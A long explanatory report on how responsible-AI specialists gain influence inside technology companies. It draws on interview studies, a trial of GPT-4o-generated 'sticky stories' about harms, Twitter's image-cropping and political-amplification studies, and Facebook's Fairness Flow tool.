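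Other participants wrote explanatory documents. One data scientist, for example, worked with user researchers on a glossary that explained fairness metrics through real situations in health care. Such documents can help engineers like those in the previous section, who couldn't understand the fairness team's terms, but they don't give anyone more time to act or a reason to accept worse results on their own targets.

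Participants also attached fairness work to procedures that colleagues already had to follow, a tactic the researchers call piggybacking. At one company, a fairness team had tried and failed several times to introduce a checklist. It then added its own questions to the privacy team's ten-question form, which every product team already had to complete before launch. The fairness team no longer had to persuade anyone to fill in a form, and people from other teams began contacting it because they wanted to work on fairness too.

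Product teams must answer a question on a compulsory form, but the job site's product manager could write "0.7" and still launch. The participants knew that attaching fairness work to privacy reviews was a limited tactic, and hoped for a separate fairness assessment once they had more support. Smaller firms may also be unable to use this tactic, since everyone who described it worked at a company with at least 25,000 employees.

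Optional ethics reviews can become compulsory over time. Some participants in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues started by asking product teams to volunteer for reviews. Their companies later made the reviews compulsory, with support from senior leaders. By then, product teams were used to the reviews and the specialists had learned how to run them.

One product manager in the 2023 study by Deng and colleagues scored models from one to ten and gave low marks to those without any fairness analysis, because engineers disliked low scores. An engineer could raise the score by adding an analysis, whatever it found. Others in the study who relied on numbers worried that the numbers left out much of what fairness meant.

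For *Pragmatic Fairness*, Smith, Madaio and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 fairness experts from universities and industry about similar compromises in testing, where business constraints often mean that evaluations have to be good enough instead of ideal. According to the 2026 review by Deng and colleagues, many of the industry interviewees had already built dedicated fairness-testing systems, but unreasonable time limits kept some evaluations superficial. The job site's team might have time only to compare all women with all men. If women over 50 were a tenth of the women on the site, an overall ratio of 0.9 could hide a ratio of 0.6 for them and about 0.93 for the other women. A quick test is still better than none, as long as the product manager doesn't take 0.9 as proof that the ranking is fair to every woman.

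### Support from the company and risk to the specialist

All these methods depend on people having the time and standing to use them. Of the 26 practitioners in the study by Rakova and colleagues, 14 worked on responsible AI as individuals and 11 volunteered time outside their official jobs. Several thought colleagues listened to their concerns because of their own seniority, so colleagues might have ignored a junior employee with the same evidence.

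Rakova and colleagues looked for features of organisations that made responsible-AI work easier, which they call enablers. Participants mentioned internal review boards, ways to escalate a problem to management and processes for holding teams to their promises. They also wanted companies to reward responsible-AI work in performance reviews. If the job site's product manager refused to fix the ratio, an escalation rule would automatically send the disagreement to an executive above both the manager and the specialist. Without the rule, the specialist faces the hard choice of whether to go over the manager's head.

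Many of the 13 groups that discussed how to combine such changes at the researchers' workshop pointed out that one could depend on another. For example, inviting employees to speak openly at a company meeting won't help much if whistleblowers have no protection. This advice is sensible, but it is based on what practitioners found helpful or hoped for. Rakova and colleagues did not compare the products of companies with and without these features.

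When a company gives its ethics specialists little support, they carry the risk themselves. Ali and colleagues observed about 40 hours of talks, conferences and webinars in 2022, in addition to conducting interviews. One participant had started the ethics programme at a previous employer and then left. He expected to be the person who discovered a serious problem just before or after a launch and had to blow the whistle without protection. He said that specialists were often too junior for the decisions they were under pressure to make.

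Ethics specialists' requests can also put their colleagues' careers at risk. An engineer who delays a launch to make a product fairer may miss the target that decides a promotion. The specialist is therefore asking for a favour that could cost the engineer money, and must stay on good terms with the engineer to ask again. One woman of colour told Ali and colleagues that people who had experienced discrimination were often the most committed to this work. She felt she had to respond diplomatically even when the pushback reminded her of racist and misogynistic internet forums.

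Fear probably affected who took part in the study by Ali and colleagues. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements, legal advice or worries about privacy. Four of those who agreed would not let the researchers record them. The study may therefore have missed the most frightened specialists, although people with a grievance may have been keener to talk.

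Reorganisations and job cuts can undo successful persuasion. An intern in the same study had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects earlier colleagues had attempted. Companies had laid off several of the specialists in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues, some after their interviews. If a specialist spends a year winning the trust of the job site's engineers and then leaves, most of that trust is lost, whereas a rule in the release procedure would remain.

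### How general these findings are

The low priority of responsible-AI work seems to be a widespread problem. About three-quarters of the studies in the 2026 review by Deng and colleagues mention it, including studies from 2019 and 2025. Understaffing is common, and practitioners at start-ups find it even harder to get support than those at large companies.

That is a count of papers, and a paper may mention the problem only briefly. Researchers may also have repeatedly interviewed people at the same few large firms. The review includes the studies by Rakova and colleagues and by Smith and colleagues, so it doesn't independently confirm their findings. Around 80% of the 161 studies had participants from the United States, while only nine had any from Asia. Most of the studies also concern older kinds of machine learning, so it is unclear how well the findings apply to companies that build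 generative AI.

The review also describes roles and procedures becoming more formal since 2023, which can be consistent with the finding about low priority. Its three examples of the change are testing for fairness, making models easier to explain and documenting them. These activities consist largely of finding, explaining and recording problems, and specialists already controlled that side of the work in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues. A company can employ more people to measure the job site's ratio, and require them to file it, without giving them more influence over the ranking.

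Practitioners across the studies reported four ways of winning support. Two of them, appealing to regulatory compliance and to long-term profit and reputation, overlap with the arguments that Ahlawat and colleagues heard. The third is to reduce the work involved, which fits with how recommender-system engineers said they weighed effort against impact. The fourth is to show customer demand, which won support for work on explaining models in two studies. If employers who pay to advertise on the job site asked for evidence that women see their vacancies, they might have more success in getting the site to act than its own fairness team.

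Of the 161 studies behind these findings, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Besides the two controlled experiments, only three studies had researchers watch practitioners at work and question them about it. Interviews are good for discovering that a company has a fairness metric and that product teams can ignore it, but not for finding out why some companies act on such metrics and others don't. For instance, specialists say that support from senior leaders helps, but leaders who support an ethics team may also hire more careful product managers, who would have fixed more problems anyway.

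Interviews also do not measure what share of advice product teams accept. Ali and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. An auditor with one of fifty recommendations rejected would count towards that figure just as much as an auditor with all fifty rejected.

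## Engineers who thought responsible AI did not apply to their work

When colleagues were indifferent, ethics specialists often looked for more willing ones. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied the indifferent colleagues, whom they call non-champions. These people have no responsible-AI role and no particular wish to promote the work, but their products may still cause harm.

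### From better templates to missing interest

A technology organisation wanted all its teams to adopt responsible-AI processes, and the researchers originally planned to help improve its templates, checklists and audits. Between April and November 2023 they sat in on three meetings of the organisation's governance team, eight project meetings and four sessions in which a governance specialist worked with a data scientist. They also talked informally with two developers and interviewed two champions from the governance team and three data scientists. In all, they observed about 22 hours of work.

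The governance team explained the goals, coached people through training materials and checked on their progress, but the data scientists still did the minimum, and only when their managers asked. One filled in a system design template but skipped the sections on fairness and validation, because only the part about data sources helped with her immediate task. Another team completed its templates afterwards to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately replied that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project".

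The researchers decided that better templates wouldn't help people who saw no reason to use the existing ones. They suspected that news coverage had led engineers to associate responsible AI with race and gender, and so to think it didn't apply to a project that involved neither, even if the project raised privacy or safety problems.

That was a conjecture based on one organisation, and the observations also fit a simpler explanation. Project teams put client deadlines first. One developer said she would use the assessment templates only if they were compulsory, which she could have said whether or not she thought they were relevant.

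### How the researchers made "sticky stories"

Nahar and colleagues decided to show engineers stories about harm from the engineers' own systems. They drew on a theory of adult learning in which people revise their beliefs after an experience that upsets their assumptions. They based the style of the stories on *Made to Stick*, a book about why people remember some messages and forget others. A "sticky story" had to be concrete, severe, surprising and relevant to the engineer's system, and the stories together had to cover diverse people and harms. In one example, maintenance software learns that hardly anyone uses a building's accessible lift and keeps postponing its repairs, until the only employee who needs the lift is trapped in it for hours.

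Suppose the hypothetical job site also has a tool that schedules interviews, and its engineers think fairness is a problem for the ranking team. They would type in a description of the tool, its purpose and a typical use. A program built around the language model GPT-4o would then work through eight steps:

1. Take a fixed list of harms, such as unequal access to opportunities.
2. List the people whom the tool affects, including some its engineers might overlook, such as sign-language interpreters.
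3. Suggest demographic details for these people, such as age and ethnicity.
4. Write a story for each combination of harm and person.
5. Write new stories, using the first batch as examples of what to avoid.
6. Group the stories by similarity into ten clusters and choose from the five smallest, where unusual stories are most likely to be.
7. Make the chosen stories more concrete and severe, with a second model checking them and asking for up to three revisions.
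8. Select the two stories with the greatest harm.

The engineers might read about a man who has dialysis three afternoons a week. Because he keeps declining afternoon interviews, the tool learns to treat him as unreliable and stops suggesting him to employers.

For comparison, the researchers generated baseline stories of similar length by giving GPT-4o a single prompt that asked for examples of harm. They then used a language model to rate 120 stories of each kind, after checking a sample of its ratings against human ones. It rated all of the sticky stories as concrete, compared with 2% of the baseline stories, 99% as severe, compared with 68%, and 78% as surprising, compared with 35%. More of the baseline stories were rated relevant (98%, compared with 89%), because some sticky stories were too dramatic to relate to.

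### What changed when engineers read them

People who don't care about responsible AI rarely volunteer for studies of it, so the researchers advertised a study of machine-learning evaluation and screened out applicants with a strong interest in responsible AI. They got usable results from 29 practitioners, five of whom turned out to be champions of responsible AI despite the screening.

Each participant assessed one of their own projects using two sections of Microsoft's responsible-AI assessment guide, one on access to resources and opportunities and the other on output that stereotypes, demeans or erases people. Participants did one section without stories. For the other, the researchers randomly gave them two baseline stories or two sticky ones.

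| Average per participant | Baseline group, no stories | Baseline group, with stories | Sticky group, no stories | Sticky group, with stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | 7.5 | 8.3 | 5.4 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm | – | 0.31 | – | 1.38 |

When given stories, the sticky group spent twice as long on the task as the baseline group and added more than four times as many new categories of harm. Baseline readers mostly skimmed, and one asked whether they could just copy and paste a scenario into the form. The champions did about equally well with either kind of story.

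One participant, who worked on code generation, said at the start that they didn't really believe in responsible AI. They associated it with software that predicts reoffending, and they spent two minutes on the first section and listed no harms. They also found the sticky stories implausible, but then admitted that their model could be biased against code not written in English.

Participants spent some of the extra time on the stories themselves. They thought aloud as they read and could ask for three more stories, and one spent 31 minutes working through five. But two stories of about 175 words take only a couple of minutes to read, so reading alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Everyone also did the section without stories first and may have improved with practice, so the comparison between the two groups is more trustworthy than the change within either one.

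The researchers counted and classified the harms but did not rate how likely they were. Because the last step of the program picks the worst stories rather than the most probable ones, an engineer with two hours a week for fairness could spend them preventing a very unlikely accident while a common, less dramatic problem continued.

The study offers much less evidence about what engineers did afterwards. Two months later the researchers emailed 25 participants, and nine replied. The six from the sticky group described changes such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection, tightening checks on labelled data and rewriting terms and conditions. Of the three from the baseline group, one vaguely intended to use AI more responsibly, one had changed nothing and one had plans but had not acted on them. Nobody inspected the products, and people who had made changes may have been more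 likely to reply. The trial therefore shows that engineers noticed more kinds of harm, but provides almost no evidence on whether their products improved.

In the conference version of the paper, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2026) note that the sample, though big enough to detect large effects, was also too small to show whether the stories work better in some organisations or fields than in others.

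### When accessibility is someone else's job

Engineers may also ignore a subject because the company has given it to another team, an attitude expressed in the title of *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there*. The study draws on interviews with 25 AI practitioners at one large technology company. Some worked on vertical teams, which serve one product or initiative, and others on horizontal teams, which advise or oversee many. On the job site, the engineers who work on ranking would be a vertical team, and accessibility specialists who advise every product would be a horizontal one. The researchers used the distinction to describe the company and did not test whether either kind of team handled disability better.

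A horizontal team relies on product teams to report problems, but its existence gives engineers a reason to stop looking for them, because they can assume the accessibility specialists are handling the subject. The engineers then never learn to recognize such problems. The specialists hear nothing from the product team and may conclude that its product has no problems.

Some of the interviews fit this account. An engineering manager whose team was building an AI communication tool wanted machine-learning colleagues to correct the team's mistakes and not dismiss it as "the accessibility folks". The manager had found some who would help, but doubted that this could work on a larger scale. A research manager estimated that 80% of his project team had no knowledge or experience of accessibility. One data scientist couldn't make out some speech recordings, which a colleague said probably came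 from people with speech disabilities. There was no plan for handling such data, so the data scientist left the recordings out of the analysis.

None of these people said they had ignored accessibility because specialists existed. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* offers more direct evidence, since it describes product managers who left responsible AI to other teams.

Other interviews in the disability study suggest that having too few specialists causes similar trouble. One manager described the panic when people discovered that a voice product lacked the captions required by company rules. She blamed the lack of an accessibility representative who could have reminded everyone. She had taken on that role unofficially for six months before a programme manager thought there might be money for more support. Another employee remembered when central accessibility experts held office hours, but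 thought the company now offered only tools and templates.

Part of the difficulty was that nobody had settled who was responsible for which problems. The company had detailed accessibility rules, written mainly for conventional screens and apps, and expected product teams to check their own work against them. It also had broader responsible-AI rules, which a central team usually enforced. Neither set of rules clearly covered an image generator that drew disabled people as angry old men in wheelchairs. One safety analyst said that reviewers raised accessibility problems that seemed especially bad, but had no clear threshold for deciding which ones to raise. For some launches, reviewers had not told teams to make sure the product worked with a screen reader.

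Another safety analyst said that testing focused on gender, race and religion but never on disability. Nahar and colleagues suspected that data scientists had a similarly narrow idea of fairness, but this analyst's job was to look for harm, so specialists may overlook some kinds of harm too.

### Not relevant, or not worth the time

Engineers might ignore responsible-AI advice because they don't see how it applies to their work, or because they do see it but have no incentive to act. *RAI Advocacy*, by Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu, reports both problems from the accounts of 22 people who promote responsible AI, 16 of them at one company. Some colleagues knew the general principles but couldn't connect them to a particular product. One advocate would point to something a team had already done, such as keeping AI away from confidential emails, and explain that this was a way to reduce harm.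 Another described leaders who said they loved responsible AI but didn't include it in the company's objectives or recognise the people who did it.

When engineers say responsible AI doesn't apply to their work, it is hard to tell whether they believe it or lack the time for it. A busy engineer may say so to end a conversation quickly, and is unlikely to look hard for a way it might apply. A researcher in the disability study often suggested that product teams test for problems affecting disabled people. The teams usually ignored the idea or crossed it off, and the researcher thought a lack of resources might sometimes be an excuse.

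The sticky-stories trial doesn't settle the matter, partly because it removed the shortage of time that recommender-system engineers had described. Participants had an hour set aside, a $35 gift card and no product manager waiting for them, so the trial shows what engineers may notice when they have time to look. It also didn't isolate the effect of relevance. Both kinds of story were about the participant's own system, and people skimmed the baseline stories even though those scored higher on relevance. The sticky stories may have worked because they were vivid and alarming.

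The evidence is clearer that engineers who see the relevance of responsible AI to their work may still not act on it. The recommender-system engineers cared about bias but gave it little time. A research engineer in the disability study noticed that an early model over-represented wheelchair users and people with cerebral palsy, and traced the problem to specific training data. He never tried to fix it, because changing the data was complicated.

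The two explanations probably matter at different stages. An engineer who sees no connection between fairness and a product won't measure anything, even when a form is compulsory. Under Microsoft's assessment guide, for example, people should enter "N/A" for any fairness goal that doesn't apply to their system. The engineers of the job site's scheduling tool could do that in good faith, and nobody would find out what happened to the man on dialysis. Once somebody has measured a problem, incentives matter more, because a binding rule can make engineers fix a problem even if they consider it irrelevant.

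If engineers must both notice a fairness problem and be willing to fix it, improving only one of these has a limited effect. Suppose 100 engineers each have a real fairness problem in their product. If 40 notice it and a quarter of those fix it, ten problems get fixed. Stories that doubled the number who noticed would raise the total to 20, as would incentives that doubled the share who acted. Doing both would raise it to 40. The figure of 20 for stories may be too high, because engineers who needed a story to notice the problem may be less willing to fix it than the others. If only one in ten of them fixed it, the total would be 14.

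## Twitter: a fairness study and a product change already under way

In September 2020, users of Twitter, the social network now called X, noticed a harm in the product. Twitter's fairness team, Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability (META, unrelated to the company Meta), measured the problem, and by May 2021 the company had changed the product. In October 2021 Twitter published a second study, which found that its timeline favoured right-wing parties. No documented change to the ranking followed.

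### Where META sat and what it could require

Twitter's job advert *META Red Team Lead* places META in Cortex, the company's central machine-learning organisation. META was therefore part of engineering, but not of any one product group. Rumman Chowdhury, who had run responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture, became its director in early 2021. The adverts do not name the executive to whom the director reported. In an interview for Tech Brew's *A "building the plane as you fly it" moment* (2021), Chowdhury said META regularly met some of the company's most senior people.

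Twitter's advert for Chowdhury's post, *Director, ML Ethics Transparency and Accountability (META)*, mostly describes an adviser. The director would help colleagues see trade-offs between fairness and business metrics, and would discuss the effects of product changes with senior leaders. The advert doesn't mention a power to block a release. A separate advert, for a red team lead who would run audits of Twitter's models, requires the lead to "ensure" that somebody addresses the harms but provides no means of compelling anyone to do so.

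META had some influence over what Twitter examined. When Twitter announced its responsible machine-learning programme in April 2021, META led a working group that included product staff, and it helped decide which issues to tackle first. Chowdhury told Tech Brew that META aimed to be "trusted consultants". The team was building a questionnaire to sort models into high, medium and low risk, and would then test the models with the people who ran them.

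All this suggests that META could advise and sometimes investigate, but had no sign-off authority. Job adverts are weak evidence, though, because they are written to attract applicants, and Twitter's release procedures may have given the team more or less power than the adverts suggest.

### How the software chose a crop

In 2018 Twitter started cropping photos with an algorithm based on saliency, an estimate of where people look first in a picture. The company wanted photos to be a more consistent size and users to see more tweets at once. The algorithm's model had learned from recordings of people's eye movements. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, describe the steps:

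1. Divide the photo into a grid of points and give each point a saliency score.
2. Find the point with the highest score.
3. If the scores on the left and right halves are nearly the same, crop around the centre.
4. Otherwise, trim either the width or the height to get the required shape, keeping the highest-scoring point inside.

The second step turns small differences into large ones. If one face in a group photo scores 0.81 and another 0.80, the preview always shows the first. Every upload of the photo gets the same crop, so a popular picture can show one person to millions of users and hide the other. Yee and colleagues call this "argmax bias", after the mathematical term for picking the option with the highest value.

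### The complaints came before the study

In September 2020 users began posting photos whose previews seemed to favour white faces. WFAE, a US public radio station, described two. The preview of one, a picture of a Zoom call, showed a white user but not his Black colleague. The other photo included both Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell, and its preview showed McConnell.

A few examples can't establish a pattern, so one user ran 92 trials with a standard set of faces on plain white backgrounds. In those trials, the software favoured Black people. Twitter responded to the complaints by saying that its own tests had found no evidence of racial or gender bias.

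Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), published on 1 October, explained those tests. Staff had joined two faces from different groups into one image, recorded which face contained the highest-scoring point, and repeated this 200 times for each pair of groups. That is too few trials to reliably find a modest bias, because chance alone can easily move the result seven percentage points either side of 50%. If the software chose white faces 54% of the time, a test of this size would miss the bias about four times in five.

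In the same post, Twitter promised to rely less on machine-learning crops and to give people more control over how their photos looked, while still saying that its analyses had not shown bias.

### What the team measured

Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra wrote the cropping study. Yee and Tantipongpipat worked in META, and Mishra came from Content Understanding Research, a team that improved Twitter's models for the content of tweets. The three collected about 4,000 photos of celebrities in November 2020 and repeated the paired test 10,000 times for each combination of groups, which cut the margin of error to one percentage point.

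Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports the gaps as differences from a 50–50 split. The table shows them as shares, with a ratio like the one for the job site.

| Pair of photos | Crop favoured the first | Crop favoured the second | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman and man | 58% | 42% | 0.72 |
| White person and Black person | 54% | 46% | 0.85 |
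| White woman and Black woman | 57% | 43% | 0.75 |
| White man and Black man | 52% | 48% | 0.92 |

The users who complained about race were right, although the average gap was smaller than the examples might have suggested. Some had also complained that the software chose men over women, but the test found that it favoured women. Users also complained that it cropped to women's bodies. In samples of 100 photos of each sex, no more than three crops missed the head, and those centred on things like the number on a sports shirt. Yee and colleagues called this small check preliminary.

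The researchers were not certain why the racial gap existed. When they scored each photo separately instead of joining two together, the gap among women shrank and the gap among men reversed to favour Black men. This fits the idea that the model responded to contrast, since lighter skin stood out against the dark backgrounds in most of the celebrity photos. Contrast would also explain the user's result on white backgrounds. But the researchers called this explanation speculative, and they had not examined whether the eye-movement data was biased.

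### Why equal crops would not have been enough

Yee and colleagues argued that retraining the model until every ratio was close to 1 would leave a deeper problem. A crop that leaves out a darker-skinned person means something different if the photo shows software engineers than if it shows criminals, and the model can't detect that difference. A crop centred on a shirt number may also look to viewers like a crop of a woman's chest. The person posting the photo knows what it is for, so they should decide how it appears.

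The researchers compared several alternatives. Choosing the focal point at random, weighted by the scores, would reduce argmax bias, but the same photo might look different each time. Averaging the high-scoring points could centre the crop on the empty space between two people. Letting users pick the point would give them full control but create extra work for people who don't care about the crop. Showing the whole photo would need no model and carry no risk of favouring anyone, but very long or wide pictures would become tiny. They recommended removing saliency-based cropping and testing the alternatives with users, particularly those from marginalised groups.

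### What Twitter changed, and when

In March 2021 Twitter began showing standard-shaped photos in full to a small group of people on its phone apps. In May it extended this to everyone and added a preview that showed users how a photo would look before they posted it. On 19 May it published the study and its code. Chowdhury told Tech Brew that Twitter now cropped unusually shaped photos around the centre.

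Twitter said the May release reduced its reliance on machine learning and that more improvements would follow. That summer it paid outsiders to look for further biases in the cropping algorithm. According to Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*, the winning entry showed that the algorithm favoured slim, young faces with light or warm skin, and other entrants found biases against people with white or grey hair and against Arabic script. Twitter later announced that it would stop cropping photos in previews.

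It is hard to credit the study with the main change because Twitter had promised to rely less on the algorithm before the researchers collected their photos. Chowdhury also said that the company introduced the new display and META then followed up with its investigation. Early results may still have reached the designers between November and March and persuaded them to show whole photos instead of offering a choice of crops. Twitter said the study had concluded that people should decide how to crop their photos, but the company had already stated the principle "what you see is what you get" in October. The study's clearest contribution was to replace an inadequate test with a good one and explain why a better-balanced model would not solve the problem.

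### A larger study with no product change

*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) had much stronger data. When Twitter introduced a personalised timeline in 2016, it left out a randomly chosen 1% of users, who kept seeing tweets from the accounts they followed, newest first. The researchers compared this control group with a sample of 4% of users who had the personalised version. The Conversation reports that the groups contained about 11.6 million and 46.5 million people, respectively.

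The researchers measured how much more likely people with the personalised timeline were to see a set of tweets:

amplification = (share of personalised users who saw them ÷ share of control users who saw them) − 1

A tweet counted as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. If 10% of the control group saw a party's tweets and 20% of the personalised group did, the amplification was 100%.

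Between April and August 2020 the study tracked 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries. In six of the countries, personalisation amplified the main right-wing party significantly more than the main left-wing one. In the seventh, Germany, the difference was not significant. The gap was largest in Canada, where the Conservatives were amplified by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. In the UK the figures were 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Far-left and far-right parties were generally amplified less than moderate ones. In the United States, right-leaning news sources were amplified slightly more than left-leaning ones, but the pattern depended on whose ratings of political bias the researchers used.

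Individual politicians' amplification had no significant connection with their party. Parties can still differ in amplification because a party's total counts each user once. Suppose two parties each have two politicians, and every politician reaches a separate ten users without personalisation and 20 with it. If one party's politicians now reach the same 20 people, its total stays at 20. If the other party's politicians reach different people, its total doubles to 40. There is no obvious way to correct a gap of this kind, because the system already treats the four politicians alike.

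The experiment also had limits. People in the control group saw tweets that other users had found through personalisation and then shared, so the true effects were probably larger than the measured ones. Twitter had also been using differences between the two groups to improve the timeline, so the timeline changed over the years.

None of this identified a cause. Chowdhury said in a tweet, reproduced in Engadget's *Twitter says its algorithms amplify the 'political right'* (2021), that explaining the pattern was much harder than finding it and that META would look into it. Huszár and colleagues suggested that parties might use Twitter differently. New York University researchers suggested another possible cause in The Washington Post's *Twitter Amplifies Conservative Politicians. Is it Because Users Mock Them?* (2021). Conservative politicians' tweets more often got "ratioed", drawing far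 more replies than likes or shares, and a system that treats replies as a sign of interest might spread those tweets further. Giving replies less weight could reduce the effect, but it would also change what people saw on every other subject.

Twitter said it needed to find the root cause before deciding "what, if any, changes" to make. The follow-up it announced in 2022 was a project with OpenMined, a developer of privacy tools, to let outsiders repeat the analysis, first on artificial data and later, it hoped, on protected real data.

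### What made the crop easier to change

The strength of the evidence doesn't explain why Twitter acted in one case and not the other. It promised to change the crop when its own tests showed no bias, but didn't change the ranking after an experiment on tens of millions of people found a gap.

Nobody had established why the cropping model favoured white faces either, so an unknown cause doesn't fully explain the difference between the two cases. Twitter could show the whole photo without knowing the cause. The cause mattered for the timeline because Twitter wanted to keep personalising it. The company also said amplification was a problem only if it came from how the algorithm was built, not from how people used the site, so it couldn't decide whether it had anything to fix until it knew the cause.

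Public pressure is the best-supported explanation for the cropping promise, which came within weeks of the complaints and referred to them directly. Specialists elsewhere said this sort of crisis had briefly made product teams cooperative. Anyone could test the crop by uploading a photo, and few people would object to seeing pictures in full. Political ranking had also been argued about for years, but any correction would probably have looked like favouritism to one side. Chowdhury told Platformer that nobody wanted Twitter to engage in "social engineering of people's voices".

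Twitter could technically remove either the crop or the personalised timeline. Millions of people had used Twitter without a personalised timeline for five years, and others could switch it off. But as far as an outsider can judge, Twitter gave up much less by removing the crop, because it was a convenience for displaying photos, whereas personalisation determined what people read. The hypothetical job site also relies on personalisation. It could stop cropping employers' logos tomorrow, but it can't show every vacancy to every user. Removing the crop was an easy choice by the rough comparison of effort and impact that recommender engineers described.

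The cropping algorithm also had a clear replacement, unlike the timeline's ranking. A newest-first feed would have removed the personalised ranking, but people who wanted to keep a ranking had no agreed standard for a politically fair one. Replacing the cropping algorithm also meant removing it, so the record can't show whether the replacement or the removal mattered more. The record also can't show whether Twitter would have made the change without the complaints.

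Closeness to engineers is the hardest influence to assess. META was part of Cortex when Twitter published both studies, so its placement alone can't explain why their outcomes differed. Working with a colleague from Content Understanding Research may have made the cropping study quicker or more credible, but that doesn't mean the team that displayed photos was equally close to META. There is also no similar finding from a fairness team elsewhere in Twitter for comparison.

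Twitter also chose to publish both of these studies. Outsiders would not know if product teams had accepted or rejected META's advice on other models. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, told WIRED that it was "hard to discern from the outside" whether META had any impact inside Twitter.

### The layoffs and the work afterwards

Platformer had warned in 2021 that budget cuts or a reorganisation could eliminate teams like META. In 2022 Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter. According to The Quint, Chowdhury told WIRED that the team's work, including important new research on political bias, was shelved while the sale was pending. In *Twitter's team focused on ethics rushed to publish research papers*, Syme describes staff hurrying to release finished studies before Musk arrived. One study, on bias in content moderation, came out three weeks before the takeover through a service that didn't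 require peer review.

On 4 November 2022, about a week after Musk took control, Twitter dismissed everyone in META except one person, who left later that month. Joan Deitchman, a senior engineering manager on the team, wrote in a post quoted by Gizmodo (2022) that "the team is gone". Deitchman added that this ended the team's research on algorithmic amplification and its development of tools for ethical AI. The dismissals were part of much wider cuts, so they are not evidence that Musk objected to a particular finding.

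Outside researchers have continued some of the work with less access. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) studied X during the 2024 US election, using accounts created to follow a few moderately partisan politicians and news outlets. Their recommendations soon filled with posts from like-minded accounts. The study adapted its measure from Huszár and colleagues but compared partisan accounts with politically balanced ones, so its results don't show whether the earlier advantage for right-wing parties had changed.

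*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) used real people's feeds from before Twitter became X. It found that the algorithm gave some accounts, including Musk's, disproportionately more exposure than a chronological feed did, and that paying for verification made no difference to visibility. Outside auditors also used OpenMined's privacy tools to examine recommendation systems at LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion, as OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* describes.

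## Facebook and Meta: voluntary fairness checks and a court-supervised one

The Responsible AI team at Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, gave engineers a tool for checking whether models worked equally well for different groups. Product teams could choose not to use it. The US government later sued over housing adverts, and the company then had to meet numerical targets for who saw them.

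### A central team without a veto

*How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021), an MIT Technology Review investigation, describes how the team began. In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had taken personal data from tens of millions of Facebook accounts. Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, then asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela to start a team to study how the company's algorithms affected society. Quiñonero had spent six years spreading machine learning through Facebook's products. He began with five people from different parts of the company, and in 2020 his group merged with a data privacy team to form Responsible AI.

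The early members expected to write guidelines for product teams. They hoped the group would eventually evaluate AI projects across the company and have the power to stop those that broke the guidelines. But former employees told Hao it was hard to get money for work that didn't help Facebook grow.

That changed in September 2018, three weeks after Donald Trump accused social media companies of bias against conservatives. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, met Quiñonero and made AI bias the team's top priority. Hao argues that Facebook wanted to protect its growth from hostile regulation. A spokesperson told her the company had built the team "because it was the right thing to do". The timing supports Hao's explanation but can't prove anyone's motives. The team got more staff and money with Zuckerberg's support, but no power to stop a release.

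### What Fairness Flow measured

The team's main tool was Fairness Flow. It grew out of software that Isabel Kloumann, a founding member of the team, had brought with her. Facebook first used it on an algorithm that recommended jobs. According to Quartz, the tool checked the quality of recommendations for men and women, and for people over and under 40. Facebook didn't say whether it had found bias or changed anything.

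Facebook's *How we're using Fairness Flow to help build AI that works better* (2021) explains how Fairness Flow works. An engineer supplies a model's predictions, the correct answers and the group each person belongs to. The software separates the data by group and calculates how well the model performed for each. It also reports how confident the engineer can be that a difference between groups is real, and can repeat the analysis automatically.

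Suppose the hypothetical job site's model predicts that women will click on 4% of the well-paid posts they see, but they actually click on 6%. If its predictions for men are accurate, Fairness Flow would show that the model underestimates women's interest. But if women do click on 4%, the tool could show that the model is equally accurate for both groups, even though women still see 70% as many well-paid posts as men.

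The tool could also check the answers treated as correct, since people often supply them. It compared ordinary reviewers' decisions with experts' decisions to help determine whether any gap arose because one group's posts were harder to judge or because reviewers applied a stricter standard to them.

Facebook called Fairness Flow a diagnostic tool that could not resolve fairness concerns on its own or analyse every type of model. Its use was "currently optional", and product teams decided how to do the measurements. Facebook wanted to require full fairness assessments eventually, but said it needed better tools and processes first. A team at Instagram, which Facebook owns, had already started adding bias assessments to its models' documentation and aimed to cover every Instagram model by the end of 2022.

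### Separating policy choices from measurement

Members of the team explain the reasoning behind this approach in *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), which divides fairness questions into three levels. At the product level, people ask whether a product's goals are fair and how it should balance different users' interests. At the policy level, they ask whether its rules suit the people affected. At the implementation level, they measure whether models and human reviewers carry out those choices equally well for every group.

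A different group is responsible for each level. Policy staff can rewrite a rule that is too narrow, and engineers can repair a model that applies a rule unevenly. Unfair product goals are the hardest to fix, because the product's leaders may need to rethink them and move staff and money.

The paper uses the example of software that removes bullying posts. Someone must first decide how to weigh two mistakes: removing an innocent post and leaving up a bullying one. Bakalar and colleagues show that the best cut-off then follows from a formula:

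cut-off = 1 ÷ (1 + *c*)

Here *c* is the harm of leaving up a bullying post divided by the harm of removing an innocent one. If the company considers a wrongful removal four times as bad, *c* is 0.25 and the cut-off is 0.8, so the software should remove a post only if there is at least an 80% chance that it is bullying.

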